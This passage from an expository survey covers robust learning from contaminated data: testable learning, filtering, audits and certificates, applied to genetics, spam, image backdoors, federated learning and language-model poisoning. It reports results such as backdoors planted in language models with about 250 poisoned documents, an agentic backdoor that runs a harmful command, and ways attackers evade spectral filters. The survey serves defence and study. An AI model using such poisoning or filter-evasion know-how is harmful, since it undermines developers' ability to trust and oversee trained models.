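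Passing the test is still enough, because polynomial regression needs only two properties of Gaussian data. In every direction, extreme scores must be rare, and no narrow range of scores may contain many patients. The second property matters because a polynomial can't jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary as a halfspace does, so it is inaccurate for patients close to the boundary. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that matching enough moments guarantees both properties. Matching higher moments would rule out the example, where two thirds of the patients have the same value.

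The original proof needs moments up to a degree of about 280,000 for ε = 0.1. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) reduced the exponent in the running time from about 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε², which matches the best ordinary agnostic learners. Testing therefore adds little to the running time for halfspaces.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) study the idea more generally in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. They fix a class of yes-or-no rules and test whether any rule gives "yes" noticeably more or less often on the real data than under the assumed distribution. About d/ε² records are enough for a class of VC dimension d. For halfspaces over 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 records instead of 10^17, although the computation may be slow.

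In Bun and colleagues' medical example, the features are uniformly distributed in the general population, and the records come from patients with a certain disease. The test looks for a small decision tree that picks out a group overrepresented among these patients. If it finds none, the disease may still be related to the features in some complicated way, but no small decision tree would reveal much of the relationship. They also prove that any testable learner for a class can serve as a test of this kind, so a testable learner must check for differences that the rules in its class could detect.

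### Why held-out patients are not enough

A can measure its rule's error on held-out patients without any of this. But the measurement doesn't show whether a much better rule exists.

Suppose ε = 1% and the measured error is 25%. One possibility is that some halfspace is almost perfect, but the algorithm missed it because the inputs were not Gaussian. Another is that the inputs are Gaussian and every halfspace errs on at least 24% of patients. A testable learner must reject in the first case and accept in the second. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use this example to show that the held-out error alone can't distinguish the two. If the hospital knows that some halfspace is perfect, it only needs to check that the held-out error is low.

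As in TDS learning, the basic definition allows the algorithm to reject harmless differences, which matters because real records are never exactly Gaussian. A tolerant version must also accept distributions close to the assumed one. Klivans and colleagues (2025) used their polynomial filter to build tolerant learners for rules that combine halfspaces, under any fixed log-concave distribution. Klivans and colleagues (2023) point out that, for halfspaces through the center, testing can also check what TDS learning assumes about A's inputs.

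For some classes, however, testing is much harder than learning. One example is the class of rules that predict +1 inside a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With d Gaussian measurements and a fixed ε, an agnostic learner needs roughly d^√d time, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any testable learner needs time exponential in d.

The proof replaces the Gaussian with a long, fixed list of points drawn from it. A tester that sees only a small part of the list can't detect the replacement. In high dimensions, almost none of these points lies in the convex hull of the others, so for almost any subset of the list, some convex region contains exactly the points in that subset. The outcomes of the points the learner has seen therefore give it no information about the outcomes of the others.

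*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) recommends self-checking as a general principle for designing algorithms. It cites a few early uses outside learning, such as estimating the number of triangles in a network.

### Testing assumptions about the noise

Under Massart noise, an adversary chooses each label's chance of being wrong but must keep it below 1/2. If the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms can then learn halfspaces whose boundary passes through the center of the distribution, to within ε of the best possible error. The best known algorithms are much slower when label errors can follow any pattern, so a hospital would like to know which kind of noise its labels have. It can't check directly, because it would need to estimate the error rate for every possible record, and it never sees the same record twice.

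In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first efficient test of such assumptions. It runs an existing algorithm for Massart noise, then checks whether any other boundary could do better than the one the algorithm found.

Suppose a learned halfspace wrongly predicts 3,000 of 10,000 recorded outcomes. If the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is purely random, tilting its boundary by 18 degrees would change about 10% of all predictions, including about 10% of the wrong ones. The tilt would therefore correct about 300 predictions and make about 700 correct ones wrong. If the corresponding percentages are about right for every possible tilt, no other halfspace can do noticeably better.

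The test divides the records into thin strips parallel to the learned boundary and compares low-degree moments in each strip with their Gaussian values. This avoids checking the boundaries one by one, which would take exponential time.

Massart noise complicates this because the adversary can flip fewer labels in some regions than in others, so the contradicted records may not look Gaussian. Goel and colleagues (2025) treat this noise as random noise at the highest permitted rate, after which the adversary undoes some of the flips. Undoing flips can only remove contradicted records, so they test those records only against upper limits. A sample that passes such a test still passes after losing some of its records.

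The running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε if the noise rate stays a fixed distance below 1/2. As with the test for Gaussian inputs, acceptance certifies the learned rule but does not prove that the noise is Massart. If the test rejects, the hospital can still try the slower testable learner, which requires no assumption about the labels.

At a noise rate of exactly 1/2, every recorded outcome is a coin toss, so every rule errs half the time and any answer is optimal. A testable learner must accept such data. But if some hidden halfspace is right slightly more than half the time, the learner may accept only if its own rule does almost as well. It must therefore distinguish pure noise from a faint pattern. Goel and colleagues (2025) show that this takes more than polynomial time as the pattern gets fainter, assuming that learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies,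 is hard.

### How much of the data is false

Some questions are harder still, because two different situations can produce the same records, or nearly the same.

Suppose a hospital has a million results on one laboratory test, and they look exactly like a Gaussian sample with mean 0 and variance 1. They may all be genuine, or the true mean may be 0.013 and 5% of the results may be false, with an average of about −0.25 and a spread that hides them among the rest. A million records are not enough to distinguish these cases reliably. If the hospital knew the data were clean, it could estimate the mean to within about 0.002, but if up to 5% could be false, it must also allow for a true mean of 0.013.

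*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that when the contamination rate is unknown, the width of a guaranteed interval for the mean shrinks only like 1/√(log n), even if all n records are genuine. Halving the width would require n⁴ records, so a hospital with 1,000 records would need a trillion. If it knew the data were clean, it would need only 4,000.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend this to many measurements. They also find a computational obstacle for statistical query algorithms, which need either roughly d^m records or exponentially many queries to produce a guaranteed region of width about 1/√m.

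Estimating the mean is no harder without knowing the contamination rate. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to convert an estimator that needs the rate into one that is essentially as accurate without it. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested estimators on data with 20% false records while varying the assumed rate from 1% to 46%, and most performed almost identically throughout. A hospital that doesn't know the rate can therefore have a good estimate but be unable to prove how good it is.

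### Whether the same rule holds at B

Suppose 10% of A's patients return, and B's patients have exactly the same mix of records. The available records are the same whether B's outcomes follow the same rule as A's or B's visiting nurses, as in the earlier example, prevent every return.

A TDS learner has to accept in both cases, since the two hospitals' inputs have the same distribution. With the nurses, a rule that is perfect at A is wrong about 10% of B's patients. This is consistent with the theorem, because λ has risen from 0 to 10%.

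Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes support an assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal explicit images. US law defines these by the image itself, so the correct label doesn't depend on where an image comes from, although the law could change.

Outcomes from B provide a direct check. If a rule makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen patients from B, its error rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence.

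When outcomes arrive one at a time, the hospital can use a betting scheme called a conformal test martingale. For each new patient, it ranks the model's error among all the errors so far. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, every rank is equally likely. The hospital starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new rank at fair odds, for example that it will be high. As long as the patients are exchangeable, the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars is at most 1%, so a balance of 100 is strong evidence of a change. A low balance is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the hospital may have bet on the wrong kind of change. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applies this method to deciding when a model needs retraining.

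Small departures from exchangeability cause only a limited loss of coverage for conformal intervals. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds this loss by a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the model's errors changes when the new data point swaps places with an earlier one.

### Backdoor or natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet's training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to classify them as cats. But people also photograph cats in hats, and a dataset containing such photographs could be identical to the tampered one. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images and labels alone whether the hat is a backdoor or an ordinary feature.

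Some features act as backdoors even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

Any method for detecting backdoors must therefore assume something about the attack or the clean data. Some methods look for examples that stand out in a network's internal features, but an attacker who knows this can make the poisoned examples blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small and can miss a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that the poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, but this can be false if the attack keeps the correct labels.

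Partition-and-vote certificates don't need to detect anything, but they are useful only if the features that matter for accuracy appear in more training examples than the attacker can change. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because many important features occur in only a few examples. This may help explain why the certificates for CIFAR-10 covered so few changes.

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The method flags the examples with the strongest feature and removes them. If the assumption is false, some other feature would make a more effective trigger, so they see no reason to flag the attacker's trigger rather than that feature. But a genuine feature can also be strong. They say one more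 picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so the method could remove data the model needs.

### What an audit can add

A hospital can resolve some of these ambiguities by checking a random sample of records against a trustworthy source. If it checks 400 records and finds 20 false ones, the contamination rate in the whole registry is 5%, give or take about two percentage points, however large the registry is.

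*Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) uses an audit to correct the training objective. A classifier gives every record a rough score for how likely it is to be genuine, and experts check a random subset. Suppose the scores for 10,000 records imply that 7,000 are genuine. Among 1,000 audited records, the scores imply 700 but the experts find only 600. Scaling this difference of 100 up to all 10,000 records lowers the estimate to 6,000 genuine records.

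Because the audit is random, this correction is right on average even if poor scores make it less precise. Gligić and Farahi apply the same correction to sums of similarities between records, which they use to measure how far a model's output is from the genuine data. They then train the model to reduce the corrected distance.

In one experiment, the task was to predict the strength of concrete after 28 days of curing. The false records came from concrete that had cured for at most seven days, and the data did not include the curing time. These records are not outliers, so methods that reduce the influence of extreme errors did no better than ordinary training. With 60% false records and an audit of 20% of the data, the corrected method had a mean squared error of 0.58, compared with about 0.76 for ordinary training.

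The hospital could also use only the data it has audited. In a simulated regression, this gave an average error of 0.169, compared with 0.110 for the corrected method and 1.449 for ordinary least squares. But the corrected method's advantage over using only audited data shrinks as the unaudited data get worse. When Gligić and Farahi trained models to generate handwritten digits and audited 10% of the images, the corrected method was better only up to a contamination rate of about 50%.

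The main drawback is the time experts must spend. Gligić and Farahi audited 1,000 of 10,000 digits, and auditing the same share of a billion web pages would be infeasible. The number of audits needed depends mainly on how much the correction varies, so they suggest starting with a small pilot audit. The sample must be random, and the experts must be right. The experiments used small datasets with a single source of false records, and Gligić and Farahi have not systematically tested the method on data with many dimensions.

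A random audit is also a poor defense against a small, targeted attack. If 100 records in a million are false, an audit of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. An expert who found one of the cats in hats would see a correctly labeled cat, and would need to know where the photograph came from to discover the tampering.

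## Applications in biology, spam filtering, vision and federated learning

Researchers began testing filtering on real data in 2017. In nearly all of these tests, they added false records to an existing dataset to see how well each method recovered the original result.

### A map of Europe from genetic data

In 2008, geneticists studied the DNA of about 1,400 Europeans at hundreds of thousands of points where people's genomes differ. They found the two directions in which the genetic data varied most and plotted each person along them. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with people from the same country close together.

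Diakonikolas and colleagues used this dataset in 2017 to test their filter. They took a version with 20 numbers per person and added false records, none of which was an obvious outlier, and the map became unrecognizable. Discarding extreme records didn't restore it, and neither did several older robust methods. The filter recovered most of the map. A robust estimator from 2016 was the only other method to produce a meaningful picture, but its map was more distorted. The researchers compared the maps by eye, so they present the result as a demonstration rather than a measurement.

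The theorem did not cover this experiment. Drawing the map requires the covariance of the data (how the measurements vary together), and the proof for covariance assumes Gaussian records. Records that cluster by country are not Gaussian. The proof also requires about d²/η² records, or 40,000 for d = 20 measurements and η = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The program tried different thresholds until it removed between half and one and a half times the expected number of false records, because a naive implementation using the thresholds from the proof had often removed nothing. This worked much better, but the user has to supply a contamination rate, and the filter then removes roughly that fraction of records whether or not they are false.

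Some of the records the method removed belonged to real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers, but removing them would be a serious error in a study of Turkish ancestry.

On simulated Gaussian data, the filter worked with far fewer records than the theorem requires. With 100 measurements per record and 5% false records, the proof for covariance requires about 4 million records. The experiment used 20,000, and the error was almost the same as with every false record removed.

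### Spam and drug design

In *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), many of the same researchers extended the filter from estimating averages to training models. Sever filters the records' gradients instead of the records themselves. A record's gradient describes how that record would change the model's weights. False records can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, which is the pattern a spectral filter detects. Sever trains a model as usual, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records whose gradients lie furthest out along it, and trains again.

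The spam detection experiment tested the method on emails from the Enron corporation, using 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing, each with 5,116 features. The false emails came from 96 different settings of an algorithm designed to get past common outlier detectors. The baselines either removed emails with unusual features, high losses or large gradients, or fitted the model to random subsets of the data.

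The drug data described 4,084 compounds with 410 features each, and the task was to predict each compound's activity. The false records pushed the model toward predicting the same value for every compound.

| Task | False records | Error on clean data | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

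Each method's spam figure is for the attack that hurt it most. On the drug data, most baselines did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted genuine records and so gave the false ones more influence. Sever's advantage there appeared only when more than about 5.5% of records were false. With very few false records, every method beat ordinary training on the original data, apparently because that data already contained natural outliers.

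At 3% false emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%, though its error stayed below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks at this level. In the other six, some of the false emails were consistent with the first model, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until it had removed others. Adding a third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) found this fix by examining the failures, knowing which emails were false. Someone defending a real spam filter would not know this and would have to guess how many rounds are enough.

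Sever proves a theorem about its algorithm but tests a simpler version. The analyzed version uses a random threshold and a stopping rule, while the tested version removes a fixed share of records, which depends on the true contamination rate, for a fixed number of rounds. The datasets were also much smaller than the theorem requires. For this kind of spam classifier, it requires about d/η examples, or 510,000 emails, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even with that many emails, the bound allows an extra loss on the order of η^(1/4), or about 0.32 at η = 1%, compared with a total loss of 1 for a classifier that always gives a score of zero. For the kind of regression in the drug experiment, the stated requirement is d⁵/η² examples, or about 10^15 compounds.

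### Averages of embeddings

Neural networks turn words and images into embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so datasets now commonly have few records relative to the number of measurements. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, by Anderson and Phillips, shows that the standard filter can fail badly on such data.

The filter stops when the largest variance in any direction is close to what clean data would show. With plenty of records, that is about 1 for standardized data. With n records and d measurements, chance alone raises it to about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n and d are both 500. If the filter expects 10% false records, its usual threshold is 1.7, so it keeps deleting genuine records until hardly any are left. In one simulation with 500 records and 500 measurements, its error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain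 average. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

which is about 6 in this case. The error fell to 1.1, about what the clean records alone would give.

They then tested the corrected methods on real embeddings. They had ChatGPT write 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means an area of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into an embedding of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the average "farmland" embedding from 400 examples, of which up to 45% had the other meaning. In similar experiments, they mixed pictures of dogs into pictures of cats, and unpleasant words into a list of pleasant ones.

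| Method | "Field" in language models | Cat pictures | Pleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy scoring, with early stopping | Nearly matched the clean average | Nearly matched the clean average | Beat the plain average |
| Median of means | Beat the plain average | Beat the plain average | No clear gain |
| Discarding the points furthest from a rough first estimate | Nearly matched the clean average in three of four models | Weaker | Weaker |
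| Spectral filter with the corrected threshold | Far worse than the plain average | Much worse | Much worse |

Quantum entropy scoring is a variant of the spectral filter that scores each record along all the high-variance directions at once, instead of only the one with the highest variance. Median of means splits the data into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the ten averages for each measurement.

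Without any false examples, no method clearly beat the plain average, and the spectral filter did much worse. The filter's proof assumes that clean records vary in a known way, which is not true of embeddings. For the cat pictures, having many more records than measurements didn't help either, and only quantum entropy scoring and median of means clearly beat the plain average.

Quantum entropy scoring did much worse without a further heuristic, which stopped it once it had removed more than twice the expected share of false records. Its guarantee also requires about d/η² records, or 77,000 for 768-dimensional embeddings and η = 10%, but the experiment had 400. The evidence for using it on embeddings is therefore that it worked in these tests.

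### Finding backdoored images

Filtering can also remove examples that plant a backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, put a small mark on some CIFAR-10 images and labeled them as the attacker's chosen class. In each attack, they added 250 or 500 of these images to the class's 5,000 genuine ones. They found that the filter could not detect the marked images from their pixels. But a network trained on the data learns to rely on the mark, so the marked images stand out in its internal features. The method therefore trains a network, filters each class by these features, and trains a new network on what remains.

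They prove this works if the average features of the marked and genuine images are at least σ√(6/η) apart, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction and η is the marked share of the class. The required distance is about 11σ at η = 5% and 24σ at 1%, so the theorem requires greater separation for smaller attacks. The proof does not show that a network will learn features this far apart.

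Filtering usually worked in experiments by Tran and colleagues. Before filtering, the networks put between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images in the attacker's class. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data. In one case, 57 of the 250 marked training images escaped the filter, but the backdoor still stopped working. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods designed for attacks on overall accuracy, including Sever, but these could not reliably detect the marked images.

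This filter can miss marked images because it checks only the direction of greatest variance, and genuine images of deer, for example, may differ more from one another than from the marked ones. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by first estimating how the genuine images vary, using the robust covariance filter from the genetics experiment. It then rescales the features so that genuine images vary equally in every direction, and applies quantum entropy scoring. The table gives the share of marked test images that the final network puts in the attacker's class. In the last two rows, the attacker split the marked images among three different marks to make them harder to find.

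| Marked training images | Different marks | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 1 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 3 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 3 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

With 125 marked images, the older filter made the backdoor stronger, because it removed genuine images and left the marked ones.

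SPECTRE's theorem also does not cover its experimental success. Each image had 4,096 features, so robust covariance estimation at η = 5% would need about 7 billion images per class, but there were about 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore reduced the features to k dimensions before filtering. No fixed k worked against every attack. With k = 20, the filter missed all the marked images in at least one case, and with k = 100 it missed 96% in the worst case. When a heuristic chose k separately for each dataset, the filter found at least 87% of the marked images in every case. Both filters also need an estimate of how many images are marked, and neither certifies individual predictions as the voting methods do.

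More recent results are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE unreliable on some datasets against a new attack. For models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings of the 2018 filter were suboptimal in more than two thirds of attack scenarios.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images and in the network's features and weights, and tested ten defenses, including both filters. No defense was fully effective. Some attacks are designed to make marked images resemble genuine ones in the network's features, which both filters rely on. These attacks left the smallest traces in the features, but they were unreliable. With 0.3% of the training images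 marked, one of them worked on 92% of test images for CIFAR-10 but only 3% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places, so an attack that gets past a feature filter may still be detectable in the images or the weights.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices or institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends a weight update to a server, which averages the updates. One malicious participant can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so researchers have proposed replacing the average with a robust estimate of the mean.

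A simple choice is the median of the updates for each weight, but its errors add up over many weights, as they did for 100 laboratory tests. A spectral filter avoids this problem, but its guarantee for data with bounded variance requires at least d/η updates, which means 20 million participants for a model with a million weights if 5% of participants are malicious. A filter may also remove honest updates that are unusual because a hospital has unusual patients, as it removed the Turkish records from the genetic data.

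Backdoors are a further problem because an attacker can plant one without changing the average update much. Hayase and colleagues describe the aggregation rules that tolerate malicious participants as protection against attacks on a model's overall quality, which is a different goal from preventing backdoors.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022) proposes a defense that keeps two models. The main model learns continually from all participants and handles the ordinary task. A second "shadow" model starts from scratch in each round and learns only from participants that a filter classifies as honest. Its training stops early, which makes it less likely to learn a backdoor. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that the shadow model does not learn the backdoor if the filter is SPECTRE.

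A later version of the same paper, *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), explains why the proof needs robust covariance estimation. Without rescaling, an attacker can place the poisoned examples near the center of the clean data along the direction that the filter checks. The filter then removes only clean examples when it removes the extremes, and the poisoned share rises. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance also fails, because it makes the combined data vary equally in every direction, so the filter cannot find the one that separates poisoned from clean examples.

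### A test on chest X-rays

In November 2025, the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organizations, listed model poisoning among the threats hospitals need to prepare for. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested whether the 2018 filter could detect poisoned images in a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. The attack added a bright square to one corner of an image and changed its label. The test measured AUROC, which here is the probability that the filter gives a random poisoned image a higher score than a random clean one.

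| Share of the training set poisoned | Chest X-rays | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Combining the filter with a method that splits each class into two clusters raised the X-ray scores to at least 0.996. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, the combination still scored only 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of test images.

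This failure probably occurred because all the poisoned images went into one of ten classes, so poisoning 10% of the whole training set added 5,000 poisoned images to that class's 5,000 genuine ones. Both groups are then equally far from the class average. The theorem by Tran and colleagues assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. The clustering method failed because it flags the smaller cluster only if that cluster makes up at most 35% of the class. A hospital could catch an attack this large by noticing that one class had doubled in size, if it knew how large the class should be.

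Tamang released the software publicly and noted that few such tools report their results in terms hospital security teams already use. The paper leaves a comparison with stronger filters such as SPECTRE for future work.

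## Applications to language models

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to poison a model without access to the developer's systems. The image experiments measured the size of an attack as a share of the training set, but for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share.

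### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

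The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder attack, in which the model had to run a harmful command after clean post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, this backdoor still worked occasionally, but far less often than when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether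 a backdoor took hold during an agent's fine-tuning. Several hundred were not enough, however, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

Even so, these results show that stating a poisoning budget as a fraction is misleading. The gibberish attack needed only 250 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and a developer might reasonably doubt that anyone could plant that many. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that automated posting on public web pages could get 250 documents into a training corpus.

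A limit on average error doesn't help much either. The trigger may never occur in ordinary text, so a model could meet the limit and still fail every time the trigger appears.

The fraction of text that is corrupted is more useful for measuring damage to a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on corpora with different fractions of corrupted text. The loss in the models' ability to predict clean text grew roughly as a power of that fraction.

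### Why a vote would need 501 models

Tolerating 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes under the vote-counting argument for partitioned data. The developer therefore needs at least 501 separately trained models if they all agree, or 835 if 80% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up. The required lead can rise to 1,001 votes if the attacker rewrites existing documents instead of adding new ones.

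Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model among 501 models would leave each with about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters. Training all 501 would take only about 1/500 of the computation needed to train the single large model. The obstacle is that models this small write poor text, and having them vote is unlikely to fix that.

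Splitting the corpus does less damage when the corpus is larger. If the attacker needs about 250 documents regardless of corpus size, the number of models can stay at 501 as the corpus grows. With 20 trillion tokens, each part would have about 40 billion, enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters. The developer would have to run 501 such models for every answer, and they would still be much weaker than one model trained on everything.

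Fine-tuning is a more realistic use because all 501 models can start from the same pretrained model. That model already writes well, so each fine-tuned model needs only enough examples to learn the new task. The certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data and does not protect against a backdoor in the pretrained model.

### Certificates for generated text

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes 100 models to write discharge instructions, and they produce "Take 5 mg daily" by voting on one token at a time. An ordinary certificate for "5" assumes that the preceding text stays the same. If an attacker can change "Take", the models will be continuing a different sentence, and the certificate no longer applies. The hospital could treat the whole answer as a single prediction, but the models will rarely write the same long answer word for word, so no answer would lead by many votes.

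In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the text does not become a particular harmful output. Changing "Take 5 mg" to "Please take 5 mg" violates stability but does no harm, whereas changing it to "Take 50 mg" could kill the patient.

Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many training examples an attacker must change to make one chosen token win. Suppose 50 models vote for "5", 45 for "10" and 5 for "50". The lead is only five votes, so the stability certificate covers just two changes. To make "50" win, the attacker's cheapest strategy is to take votes from whichever token is ahead:

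1. Move five votes from "5" to "50". The count is now 45, 45 and 10.
2. Take votes equally from "5" and "10". After another 24, the count is 33, 33 and 34.

This takes 29 changes, so the validity certificate against "50" covers 28.

The stability certificate for a longer passage is the lowest certificate among its tokens. To certify against a harmful phrase, the algorithm gives every model the beginning of the phrase and calculates how many changes would make the models vote to continue it. The hospital has to specify the phrase in advance, so the certificate doesn't cover the same bad advice worded differently.

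Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model, so each copy learned from 100. For at least half of the test cases, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the agent call a different valid tool, which is nearly the maximum possible with 500 models. The percentage is half that if each altered example counts as two changes. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, so some of the guarantees apply to wrong choices.

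The certificates were much weaker for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. With 20 models, the best voting method certified about the first eight tokens of an answer as stable on average when one training example was changed, and about one token when nine were changed. The certificates for validity covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one change and 8 to 9 with nine. A collective certificate guaranteed validity for more than 21 tokens even with nine changes, but it assumes that the attacker has to succeed on many prompts at once.

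Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack that made models mention a chosen company, politician or topic after a trigger. It poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate for 20 models could cover. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% against the vote. Voting may not be the main reason for the lower rate, because roughly 10% of each model's data was poisoned. Each of the 20 models also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may have learned less of the backdoor.

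Running the models takes a lot of computation. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 150 seconds with 500 models and 0.3 seconds with one. Running all 500 in parallel would restore the original speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the vote about six times faster, because the models could share the rest of the computation. It also lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes required for an attack to 163. For longer text, every model has to vote on each token before any of them can continue.

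### Preference data with false labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training. For each pair of answers, it computes a margin m, which measures how much more the new model favors the preferred answer than the original model did. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), so training keeps pushing the margin up. If the preference label is reversed, training pushes the model toward the worse answer.

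One variant, rDPO, assumes that each label flips at random with a known probability q, and replaces the loss with

((1 − q) · loss with the recorded order − q · loss with the order reversed) / (1 − 2q)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. When the flip probability q is 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.125 times the loss for the reverse order. The correction is exact only for random label noise, so an adversary who chooses which preferences to flip can defeat it.

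Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply distributionally robust optimization to DPO. Their method prepares for three kinds of shift at once: a different mix of user groups, different prompts, and different preferences. For preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be flipped. The worst-case loss is then

log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ · max(m, 0)

The second term penalizes large margins, which lowers the ideal margin from infinity to log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 for ρ = 10%. The model therefore never becomes completely confident in any one preference.

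The theorem bounds the distance between the learned weights and the ideal weights for this robust objective. The bound shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples from the smallest user group, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples. The proof assumes a log-linear model, which learns only one set of weights on top of fixed features, so the theorem doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. It also doesn't guarantee that a model with the ideal weights would behave safely.

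In a test with all three shifts, a model with half a billion parameters agreed with the correct preferences 85.3% of the time after TPO and 82.6% after DPO. Under poisoning, rDPO did best when the flips were random, as its design would suggest. When the attacker flipped the clearest preferences, a method called Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates, and TPO did best at higher ones. None of these results is a provable guarantee against poisoning.

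### Corrupted documents at the time of the answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database or the web for relevant documents and give them to the language model along with the question. An attacker can plant a false document that the search will find, without touching the training data. Since a typical search returns at most 20 documents, certificates take much less computation here than in training.

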